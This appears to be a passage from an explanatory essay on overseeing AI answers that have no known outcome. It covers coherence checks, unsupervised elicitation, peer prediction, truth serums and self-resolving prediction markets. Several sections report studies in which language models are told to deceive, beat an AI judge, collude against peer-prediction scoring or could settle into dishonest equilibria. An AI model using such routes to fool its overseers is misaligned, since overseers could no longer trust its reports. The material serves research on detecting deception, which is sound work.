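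Some of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to be better at everything. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten checks together. The second measure's correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. The correlations also compare forecasters' overall performance, so they may help an overseer choose between two models, but they don't show that a consistent set of answers to one question is right.

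Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer related questions and then adjusted its probabilities to remove the sure profit. The adjusted probabilities were more consistent on the checks they had corrected for, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. This fits the small gain in the Brier example above. It also suggests that consistency will stop being informative once developers train models to pass the checks.

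The conditional check is useful before the bus vote, but once the vote has failed, the probability that it passed is 0, so both sides of the equation are 0 whatever answer the model gives about traffic. An overseer then has to run the checks under the supposition that buses are free. For example, if under that supposition the model gives a 0.2 chance of a bus strike, a 0.1 chance of the 5% drop with a strike, and a 0.7 chance of the drop without one, its overall probability for the drop should be 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58.

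In the quarrel, "the dog owner was in the wrong" and "her friend was in the wrong" are not negations of each other, because both people or neither may have been in the wrong. A generator of linked questions that treated the two claims as opposites would report errors where there are none. Some philosophers also allow credences in a borderline claim and its negation to add up to less than 1. On that view, a model that gives 0.4 to a borderline claim about AGI and 0.4 to its negation may be describing the vagueness correctly, and a bookmaker could not profit from the gap because nothing would settle the bets.

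### Predictable changes of mind

Coherence also constrains how credences change over time. If someone gives a claim 0.6 but expects to give it 0.8 after thinking it over, they already have a reason to say 0.8. A rational reasoner may expect to change their mind, but the average of their possible future credences, weighted by how likely each is, should equal their current credence. For example, someone at 0.6 might expect new evidence to move them to 0.8 or 0.4 with equal probability, which averages to 0.6. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

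A single change of mind doesn't reveal a violation, because the evidence may simply have pointed that way. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, therefore looked for a pattern across many questions. They recorded a model's belief before and after reasoning and fitted a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × earlier belief + constant.

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score, and it should be close to 0. If *M* is 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 will on average move 0.06 further upwards than one that starts at 0.2, so the gap between them widens. The researchers call this belief entrenchment, meaning that the reasoning tends to reinforce the model's initial leaning.

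They tested six models on forecasting questions, opinions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and paper acceptance decisions at a machine learning conference. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step on forecasts, 0.086 on acceptance decisions and 0.103 on the value-laden forum opinions. The abstract lists forecasting among the more affected subjects, but forecasting had the lowest average of the three. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped, lowering the overall average from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated forecasts, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

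On forecasts, larger scores went with worse accuracy. A score near zero corresponded to a Brier penalty slightly below 0.25, the penalty for always saying 50%, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to a penalty above 0.25. He et al. did not show this link for paper reviews, and they attribute this to noise in the conference's decisions. For the opinions, there was no accuracy to measure.

A predictable drift shows that something is wrong with the earlier or the later belief, but not which of them is worse. If a model's first answers are too cautious, its later, more extreme ones may be an improvement. The drift could also come from how belief was measured. He and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning and rate the belief it expressed, so a model that opens with hedged language and ends with a firm conclusion could appear to become more certain even if its credence hasn't changed. GPT-4o's ratings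 agreed fairly well with those of two people, though each person rated 20 problems or fewer.

The test is easy to pass for bad reasons, since a model that never changes its probability gets a perfect score. It seems most useful as a warning. If a model that leans slightly against the dog owner after one sentence nearly always ends up strongly against her, its final confidence depends partly on where it started.

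### Logical induction

Dutch book arguments set a standard that is hard to meet. Mathematics determines whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, so the laws of probability require a credence of exactly 0 or 1. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can take money from anyone who says 0.1, yet 0.1 is a sensible credence for someone who has not computed it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the standard so that a reasoner with limited time can meet it.

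"Logical Induction" describes a hypothetical market with a price for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. Each day a mechanical process proves more theorems, and traders buy and sell at that day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means compatible with the theorems proved so far. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit them.

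The paper proves that an algorithm can generate such prices. Roughly, for any one trader there are prices it cannot exploit. The algorithm merges more and more traders into one and each day searches for prices that this combined trader cannot exploit. Over time the prices come to obey the laws of probability. They also settle near 10% for claims that some far-off digit of π is a 7, if no efficient method can predict those digits.

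Some sentences are undecidable: the axioms neither prove nor refute them, so nobody ever learns whether their shares pay. Traders can still correct the prices of these shares by exploiting logical links between sentences. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two undecidable sentences is true. A trader who buys ten shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents, spends $5 on shares worth at least $10 together. If the trader could keep doing this, the gains would have no limit, so the prices have to rise.

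The limiting price of an undecidable sentence must also be above 0. If the price fell to 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents and so on, without spending more than $1 in total. The sentence can never be disproved, so every share could still be worth $1, and the trader's possible gains would grow forever. For a similar reason, the limiting price must be below 1.

This result shows that a credence can be constrained even when the answer will never be known. It should fit with the credences in related claims, and it shouldn't reach 0 or 1 without a disproof or proof. But these constraints don't determine a single correct probability. The guaranteed distance from 0 and 1 can be tiny for a complicated sentence, and the paper's calibration results cover only sentences that the axioms can prove or disprove.

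The theory is less useful for a practical system. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "ultimately impractical", because the algorithm is very inefficient and its guarantees concern the long run. They also prove that one could ruin all the prices on a particular day and still have a logical inductor, so the theory doesn't guarantee that any particular probability a model states today is sound. The comparison with AGI is also loose. An undecidable sentence has exact terms but can't be proved or disproved from the given axioms, whereas the AGI question is open because the meaning of "AGI" is unsettled.

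### Eliciting answers without labels

Researchers have also used coherence to find answers, as well as to test the ones a model states. They hope that a model contains knowledge that its stated answers leave out, and that this knowledge is more coherent than any other answers the model could give. *Contrast-consistent search*, which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, looks for this knowledge in the model's internal states. It gives the model a claim and its negation, then trains a small classifier on the resulting states. Without using any correct answers, it trains the classifier to give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1 and are far from 0.5.

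Properties other than truth also satisfy these conditions. For example, a newspaper with firm opinions would endorse one statement in each pair of opposites and reject the other, so a classifier that tracked the newspaper's opinions would meet the conditions as well as one that tracked truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that methods of this kind often fail to find knowledge because many prominent features inside a model meet the same requirements. The conditions also don't determine which of the classifier's two outputs means "true".

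*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes adding more constraints by using several rewordings of each claim, a set of related claims, and a classifier for each layer of the model. It suggests that if all of these could be made to agree closely, one might say that the model has beliefs about the claims. If they could not, the model may have only conflicting rules of thumb, with no single credence to extract. More constraints would still not rule out the newspaper's opinions, provided those were coherent.

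Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took a different approach, which they call internal coherence maximization. It searches for a set of true/false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. For examples *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on with labels *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the score is

α × Σ log P(*yᵢ* given *xᵢ* and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

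where α sets the relative weight of the two parts. If the labels mark which solutions to a set of sums are correct, a model that understands arithmetic can infer a missing label from the rest. If they are random, it can't. The contradictions come from simple rules, for example that two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right.

The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this causes. The search keeps the new label if the score rises. It sometimes keeps the label even if the score falls, but less often as it goes on, which helps it escape from a bad start. After the search, the researchers train the model on the labels it has produced.

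| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking school mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better assistant reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which blog author is male | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

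The supplied labels were correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each was one person's rating and the final test was the majority view of four people. On the blog task, people scored about 60%, so the method recovered an ability that human labels would have hidden. The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to the newspaper problem, because popular opinion and truth often disagree in that set and the method's labels followed the truth. Wen and colleagues could not rule out that the model had seen the benchmarks in training, but they give several reasons to think this doesn't explain the results.

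The method can fail in two ways. Without the rules against contradictions, the search can give every example the same label, which makes each label trivial to predict. This almost always happened on Alpaca. The method also failed on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. It picked the preferred poem in each pair no more often than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems corresponds to that preference.

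*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It treats the most coherent set of answers as the one that the original model can describe most briefly. Choosing that set improves accuracy if the original model's expectations are already a good approximation of the process that generates the correct answers. The claim that coherence can do this without labels is partly conjecture. On this account, the method finds the concept that is simplest for the original model to describe, and whether that concept is the truth depends on what the model learned from its training text.

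This is a serious limitation where nobody has the answers. "True" and "what a well-informed person would say" give the same labels on almost every question that people can check. They may differ exactly where a model knows more than people do, and both sets of labels could be highly coherent there. Wen and colleagues also found that their method's labels worked better in prompts than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. They suggest that the labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the mistakes fit it too, and checking the labels against one another is unlikely to expose them.

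For personal quarrels, the method would probably find the moral standard that comes most naturally to the model, perhaps the one common in the forums it learned from. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether a model interprets a written set of principles as intended.

### When more than one rating is defensible

Even when an overseer has human ratings to test an AI judge against, an item may have more than one correct rating. Developers usually ask people for one rating per item, combine the ratings, and choose the AI judge that agrees with the result most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that this procedure can select the wrong judge when items have several correct ratings. In its experiments, the judge chosen this way performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

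For example, suppose raters read 100 accounts of quarrels and must say, yes or no, whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. In 50 of them, only "yes" is defensible. In the other 50, either answer is defensible, but most raters pick "no". Judge A gets 10 of the clear cases wrong and happens to match the majority on all the open ones. Judge B gets every clear case right but says "yes" in 30 of the open ones.

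| | Agreement with the forced ratings | Share of defensible verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 90% | 90% |
| Judge B | 70% | 100% |

The forced ratings favour Judge A, the only judge that makes real mistakes, because an answer key made from them includes the raters' habits, such as giving the storyteller the benefit of the doubt.

Forced ratings also hide the reason for a split. If half the raters say the dog owner was in the wrong, they may be divided into two camps that are both certain, or they may all think either verdict is reasonable and have picked one at random. An overseer can tell these cases apart by asking raters to mark every verdict they consider defensible. In the first case each rater would mark one verdict, and in the second each would mark both.

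The overseer can then accept any verdict that enough raters marked. This weakens the test, because an item on which every verdict is acceptable provides no information about the judge. Raters in a hurry could also mark every verdict, so the overseer would need to mix in clear cases, as with a model that may answer "ambiguous".

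## Scoring answers against other answers

The checks so far compare a model's answers with its own other answers. Economists have also studied peer prediction schemes, which need no answer key because they pay each participant according to how their answer relates to other people's. The participant whose answer stands in for the missing outcome is called the reference agent. Since the payment depends on what others say, honesty usually earns a participant the most only if the others are honest too. Designers therefore aim for an honest equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own.

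### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme, output agreement, rewards two people if their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in 2004 in a computer game that collected labels for pictures. Two strangers saw the same picture and scored points when they typed the same word. To make cheating harder, the game banned some words and gave players a new partner for each picture.

Lehmann illustrates the weakness with a picture of a lynx. A player who recognises it as an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the other player will, does better by typing "lynx". In theory, such a scheme can extract at most what everyone already knows. This is a serious defect for oversight, where the most valuable answers are those only the strongest model could give. A model that noticed a fault in a town's traffic counters would have no reason to report the fault if it expected the other models to miss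 it.

Scoring people against the average of many answers helps somewhat. If they think the average is closer to the truth than their own guess, their best estimate of the truth is also a good prediction of the average. Lehmann cites an experiment on unlikely events in which this method improved accuracy about as much as Brier scoring did. But someone who knows more than the crowd still has a reason to move their answer toward the average they expect.

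### Peer prediction with a known prior

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the first peer prediction mechanism in 2005. It uses each answer to forecast what someone else will say, then scores the forecast against that person's actual answer.

Suppose everyone starts with a credence of 0.2 that free buses would have cut the town's traffic by at least 5%. Two engineers then each study a different town that tried free buses. If the claim is true, a study comes out positive 80% of the time. If it is false, a study comes out positive 30% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the following:

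| Engineer's own study | Credence in the claim | Chance that the other study is positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Negative | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Each engineer reports only "positive" or "negative". The scheme converts "positive" into a forecast of 0.50 that the other engineer will report "positive", and "negative" into a forecast of 0.33. It then scores the forecast with the logarithmic rule, where higher scores are better. An engineer with a positive study expects a score of −0.69 from reporting it honestly and −0.75 from lying. An engineer with a negative study expects −0.64 from honesty and −0.69 from lying. Honesty has the higher expected score in both cases because the logarithmic rule is strictly proper, as *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) notes.

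The engineer with the positive study only has to think the other engineer is more likely to agree than she would have thought without her study. She doesn't have to believe the claim or expect agreement.

The scheme assumes that everyone starts with the same probabilities (a common prior) and differs only in the evidence they have since received. Whoever runs the scheme must also know that prior and how people update from it. Lehmann thinks these assumptions are unlikely to hold in most applications.

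Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If both engineers always report "negative", each scores log(2/3) = −0.41, more than they would score by being honest, and neither gains by switching alone. In 2014, Gao and colleagues tested this by having online workers play a simple version repeatedly. According to Lehmann, the workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and a control group on fixed pay was more truthful. The experiment made cheating easy, and honesty took no effort, so the scheme might work better on questions that require research.

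Later schemes use many questions to remove the incentive to always give the same answer. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes one, the Peer Truth Serum, which rewards agreement in proportion to 1/*R*, where *R* is the answer's frequency across similar questions. In the bus example, 40% of studies are positive in the long run, so agreement on "positive" earns 2.5 and agreement on "negative" earns 1.67. Honest engineers earn 1.17 on average. If everyone always says "negative", its frequency rises to 1 and everyone earns only 1. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies a related many-question scheme to language models and allows their priors to differ, provided the questions are similar.

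But even these schemes can't distinguish a group that reports honestly from one in which everyone reports the opposite of what they found, because both produce equally strong agreement.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need to know the prior in advance. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will give each possible answer. Someone who gives answer *k* receives

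log(*x̄ₖ* / *ȳₖ*) + α Σ *x̄ⱼ* log(*yⱼ* / *x̄ⱼ*).

Here *x̄ⱼ* is the share of people who gave answer *j*, *ȳⱼ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *yⱼ* is this respondent's own prediction. The sum runs over all possible answers. The first part rewards answers that turn out more common than people predicted. The second part, weighted by α, penalises inaccurate predictions and is zero for a perfect one.

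Suppose 30% of respondents say the dog owner was in the wrong in the cottage quarrel, and the geometric mean of all respondents' predictions of that share is 20%. Each person who gave that answer scores log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 on the first part. The other 70% score −0.11 if the predicted share for their answer was 78%, so a minority answer can score higher than the majority answer.

People expect to score better by answering honestly because their own answers are evidence about how common those answers are. In a large crowd of engineers like the two above, those with positive studies would predict that 50% of the studies are positive, and those with negative studies would predict 33%. An engineer with a positive study therefore expects the average prediction to be below 50%, and "positive" to be more common than predicted. By the same reasoning, an engineer with a negative study expects "negative"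 to be more common than predicted.

This argument also depends on a common prior. If people start with different beliefs about what others think, their predictions can differ for reasons other than their evidence. Lehmann reports that priors often differ in published datasets. He also describes a survey of energy experts in which forecasts that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25%, or by more than 50%, received high scores, while forecasts of 26–50% received a negative score. Scores that worked as intended would not reward both a lower and a higher forecast while penalizing the one in between.

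The original scheme needs many respondents, although later variants work with two or three. It also accepts only answers in categories, so it can't directly elicit a probability.

In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining why. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it does seem to work. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but 47% when told that the scoring rewarded honesty. People who really had to pay gave 44%. This shows that people respond to the promise, but it doesn't test the formula. The promise may be false, since honesty maximises the reward only if everyone else is honest and the formula's assumptions hold.

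### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed using the same comparison to choose a crowd's answer, by selecting the one whose actual share of responses most exceeds its predicted share.

The slides for Qiu, Carroll and Allen's *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), discussed below, include a puzzle that suits this rule. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before it is back where it started? The correct answer is 4, because going around the larger circle adds one turn to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. The puzzle appeared in a US college admissions test in 1982, and the person who set it got it wrong.

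Suppose 70% of a crowd answer 3 and predict that 90% of people will say the same. The other 30% correctly answer 4, but they know that 3 is a tempting mistake and predict that 80% will choose it. The average prediction for 3 is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%, above the actual 70%. The average prediction for 4 is 13%, below the actual 30%, so the rule picks 4 even though most people answered 3.

The rule works here because people who know the answer can also predict the common mistake. But people with a mistaken fringe view often also know what most others think. Suppose 80% of a crowd hold the correct view and predict that 95% share it, while 20% hold a fringe view and predict that 85% hold the correct one. The average prediction for the correct view is 93%, above its actual 80%, so the rule picks the fringe view. The theory excludes this case by assuming that everyone reasons correctly from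 a common prior, but a fringe group may not.

Lehmann reports that the rule beat majority voting and confidence-weighted voting in the original studies, but that both are weak baselines. In several later studies, the rule did little or no better than simpler methods.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, designed a scheme for questions like the one about free buses. Forecasters asked to predict deaths in a pandemic with and without a mask mandate may predict more deaths with one, even if they think masks save lives, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. The researchers avoid this problem by asking forecasters to suppose that the policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same.

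They then recruit forecasters with strong track records, divide them into two independent groups, and have each forecaster predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the hope that, if the groups expect each other to aim for accuracy, they will naturally converge on the most accurate answer.

The scheme has bad equilibria too. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could settle on 0 without any thought, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium because no one gains by changing their answer alone.

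Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the work, that the others know someone will do it, and that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number. The last assumption is strong. Policy questions are often hard because careful researchers interpret the same evidence differently.

Private knowledge also remains a problem. Suppose a forecaster finds a useful article in a rarely read language and thinks each person in the other group has a 10% chance of finding it. With 50 people in that group, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so Karger and colleagues conclude that she has a good reason to use it. But one reader has little effect on the other group's median, so the argument works only if that reader persuades most of the group. This is why the researchers want information to flow freely within each group.

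A randomised trial of reciprocal scoring recruited 1,284 participants online and gave each of them ten forecasting tasks. One group had no reward for accuracy, one was rewarded under a proper scoring rule, and the reciprocal scoring group earned more by predicting the forecasts of superforecasters. Forecasts under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those of the unrewarded group. They were slightly less accurate than those under the proper scoring rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to Lehmann, the two rewarded groups spent about the same amount of time and consulted about the same number of sources.

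The trial used an unusually trustworthy reference group. Its superforecasters were scored against real outcomes, and participants probably assumed that the superforecasters' predictions were close to the truth. Lehmann therefore thinks the trial was closer to a test of scoring against an average than of two groups predicting each other. The trial does not show what happens when no one is ever scored against real outcomes.

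In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were similar and gave a clear ranking of the policies, and Karger and colleagues judged that the recommendations still looked sound in hindsight. But nobody could observe the true effects, and teams that read the same research may agree because they share its errors. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the method for forecasts of global catastrophes, where checking accuracy would be even harder.

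### Why Lehmann does not recommend these schemes yet

After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend any of them yet for science, policy or business. The main obstacle is their complexity, since incentives can't work as intended if participants don't understand them. Many experiments also used participants who did barely better than guessing, which leaves little accuracy to improve, or paid a bonus only to the top scorers, which changes the incentives.

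Lehmann argues that researchers should compare these schemes with simply asking people, because the schemes are needed where a proper scoring rule isn't available. Simply asking often works well but demands little effort, and one of the better experiments suggests that a scheme can increase effort. Participants had to identify which of two boxes of marbles was the correct one, and could do extra unpaid tasks to draw marbles from it. People paid according to others' answers did more of these tasks than people on fixed pay, but fewer than people paid for being right. The scheme in that experiment is a bet, and some other versions run sequentially and work as markets.

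The formula's complexity may matter less for AI models. A developer can use the payments as a training reward, and training can move a model towards whichever answers get more reward, even if the model does not understand the formula. Training could also lead models to the dishonest equilibria, as happened with Gao and colleagues' workers.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu and colleagues adapted a mechanism by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu for training and evaluating language models. It has three roles. Two models, the source and the target, answer the same question independently. A third, the expert, predicts the target's answer, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source's reward is

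log P(target's answer given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for what the target wrote from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the source loses 0.69. The participants take turns as source and target and don't know which role they have. The expert can receive a logarithmic score for its two predictions, which gives it a reason to state them honestly.

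The researchers show the expert three earlier questions with both models' answers, then a new question with the source's answer. They then measure the probability that the expert assigns to the target's actual text. Most of that text is reasoning, so the score depends largely on whether the source's reasoning helps predict the target's.

The paper's first theorem shows that if all participants and experts have a common prior, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The average reward for honesty equals the mutual information between the two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Altering an answer can't add information about the target's answer, so a source can't gain on average by lying when the rest of the group is honest. Other equilibria can give the same rewards, though. For example, if every model swapped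 "true" and "false", the expert would learn to interpret the swapped answers and the rewards wouldn't change.

The second theorem drops the common prior. It assumes instead that the participants and experts draw their priors from the same population, and that these priors don't differ without limit. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants (*n*) and experts (*m*):

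*m*, *n* ≥ (16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε) × log((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε + |*A*|/δ).

*I*₀ limits how strongly one answer can bear on another, *L*₀ limits how far the priors can differ, and |*A*| is the number of possible answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by being dishonest while everyone else is honest. For *I*₀ = *L*₀ = 1, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Fewer may well be enough in practice, but the main experiments had four participants and one expert, so the theorem gives them little direct support. The theorem also doesn't show that honesty earns higher scores than other equilibria.

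The training experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine, and the scheme had no access to the correct answers. The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. It worked better than training on the ratings of an AI judge, a model asked directly how good each answer is, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

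The method restored abilities that the model already had. The same training barely changed the accuracy of an ordinary Llama model that had not been through the deceptive training. Three of the four models that supplied answers were also honest copies of the same model, so honest answers had many similar answers to predict.

The researchers told some copies of a model to give convincing false answers and tested whether the scores could identify the deceptive copies. The AI judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size. In one test, an expert with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model above the deceptive copy on 78.5% of questions.

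Larger experts often did worse. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A weak juror relies on the informant more than a capable one, who can work out much of the case alone, so honest or misleading testimony affects the weak juror more. This could explain why a strong expert finds the source less useful, but it doesn't fully explain the negative numbers below, which are correlations between each method's scores and whether individual answers were correct.

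| Parameters of expert or judge | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| AI judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The paper notes that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low. The scores track accuracy better when averaged over whole subjects, with a correlation of 0.50. But with the largest expert, correct answers tended to get lower scores than wrong ones. An overseer therefore has to choose the right expert, and the researchers recommend testing candidates on tasks with known answers.

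### Shared errors and unclear questions

Every question in these experiments had a known answer, which the researchers used to check whether the method worked. The correlation between scores and accuracy varied widely by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' priors may differ less in science and mathematics. If so, the method is weakest on the kinds of question for which overseers most often have no known answer.

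Even where the theorems apply, they guarantee only that models will report their own views, which may be mistaken. A shared misconception can even earn a higher reward than real evidence. In the bus example, an engineer's positive study earns 0.22 because it raises the probability of another positive study from 0.40 to 0.50, but the average reward over all results is only about 0.01. Suppose the engineers skip the studies and copy from a handbook with two equally common editions, one that says free buses work and one that says they don't. If two engineers working on the same question have the same edition 90% of the time, their average reward is about 0.37, even if neither edition contains any evidence about traffic.

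If every model always made the same mistake, the expert would predict it and the reward would be close to zero. Shared errors earn a reward when only some models make them, or when they appear only on some questions. Models trained on overlapping text probably share many such errors. Wen and colleagues' method of finding labels that predict one another has a similar weakness within a single model.

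Qiu and colleagues also tested the objection that the score might only reward similarity to an honest majority. They used equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions of models from three families, and weak experts still did well. The results were similar with a model that had learned to mislead people from ordinary training on human feedback rather than from instructions to deceive. These tests show that the method can detect some deception without an honest majority, but not that it can detect a mistake that honest models share.

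Collusion is a harder problem. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest models still tended to score higher, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The deceptive models all received the same instruction to deceive but did not coordinate their answers, so real collusion could be worse. The paper leaves collusion as an open problem. It suggests using large and diverse groups, possibly including people, which would also make it harder for a model to be sure that it alone knows something. In the slides, however, the presenter calls this remedy a heuristic and is "not satisfied" with it for either problem.

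For the free buses, an overseer could reduce the risk of shared errors by giving the models different evidence and testing the scheme on towns where the policy went ahead. The overseer could also use reciprocal scoring with two groups of forecasters, particularly if they regularly face questions that do resolve.

Two models may agree on whether a system is AGI because they learned the same definition of AGI. The source's answer then helps the expert predict the target's answer by revealing that definition, though the models may know nothing more about the system. Giving every model the same explicit definition would at least make their answers depend more on the system's abilities.

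Most of these schemes assume that participants receive noisy evidence about a shared truth, and Lehmann doubts that this holds for philosophical questions. In one experiment, people who were told that a "truth serum" scoring rule would reward honesty changed their answers on four of seven philosophical questions. A follow-up with different questions found no effect. Neither study could show whether the answers improved.

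In the cottage quarrel, a working truth serum would encourage judges to state their own verdicts, even unpopular ones. That could help an overseer who suspects that a model only tells people what they want to hear. But if many models have learned to side with whoever tells the story, one model's bias helps to predict another's, and the scheme may reward that bias.

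## Prediction markets that settle without an outcome

In most peer prediction schemes, participants answer without seeing what the others said. In a prediction market they answer in turn, everyone can see the current price, and the price serves as the group's combined probability. An ordinary market settles once the outcome is clear. For example, a share in "traffic fell by at least 5%" pays $1 if it did and nothing otherwise. If the town never made its buses free, the organiser has to settle the shares some other way. Researchers have proposed using the last trader's opinion or the evidence that traders submit. Some existing markets settle disputes by a vote.

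### Paying for a better probability

In 2003 the economist Robin Hanson proposed the market scoring rule, which turns a proper scoring rule into a market. The organiser posts a starting probability. Traders arrive one at a time, and each may replace the current probability with their own. After the outcome, each trader receives the score of their own probability minus the score of the one they replaced. The logarithmic version, as Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, write it, pays

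β × (log *qₜ* − log *qₜ₋₁*).

Here *qₜ* is the probability that trader *t* gave to whatever actually happened, *qₜ₋₁* is the probability the previous trader gave it, and β sets the size of the stakes. With β = 1 and a starting probability of 0.5, three trades might go like this:

| Trader | Change in price | Payment if the claim is true | Payment if it is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 to 0.7 | +0.34 | −0.51 |
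| Second | 0.7 to 0.6 | −0.15 | +0.29 |
| Third | 0.6 to 0.9 | +0.41 | −1.39 |
| Total | 0.5 to 0.9 | +0.59 | −1.61 |

Traders can't change the score they have to beat, so they do best on average by stating their own credence. If the first trader's credence is 0.7, she expects to earn 0.7 × 0.34 − 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.08. The intermediate scores cancel out, so the total the organiser pays depends only on the first and last prices. For a yes/no question that starts at 0.5, this total is at most log 2, or 0.69.

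Traders would make the same profit or loss by buying shares from an automated dealer. The first trader's move is equivalent to buying 0.85 "yes" shares for $0.51 as the price rises from 50 to 70 cents. If the claim is true, the shares pay $0.85 and her profit is $0.34.

### Using the last report as the answer

Organisers have several reasons to want a market that doesn't wait for the outcome. Lehmann gives the example of asking people for the probability that their firm will go bankrupt next quarter. They have a reason to say zero, because they can't expect a bankrupt firm to pay them. For choosing between policies, economists have proposed running one market for each option. But Srinivasan and his co-authors, whose design follows, note that these markets still need an eventual outcome, and that every option must have some chance of being chosen, so the town would have to decide its bus policy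 partly by lottery.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the last trader's probability. Their preferred design has four steps:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, combines them with their own evidence, and reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small probability α.
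3. The last trader becomes the reference agent, and that trader's probability *r* stands in for the outcome.
4. The last *k* traders, including the reference agent, receive a flat fee. Every earlier trader receives

*r* log(*qₜ* / *qₜ₋₁*) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *qₜ*) / (1 − *qₜ₋₁*)),

where *qₜ* and *qₜ₋₁* are now the probabilities of "yes".

This is what an ordinary market scoring rule would pay on average if the claim came true with probability *r*. If the last report is 0.7, each "yes" share is worth 70 cents and each "no" share is worth 30 cents.

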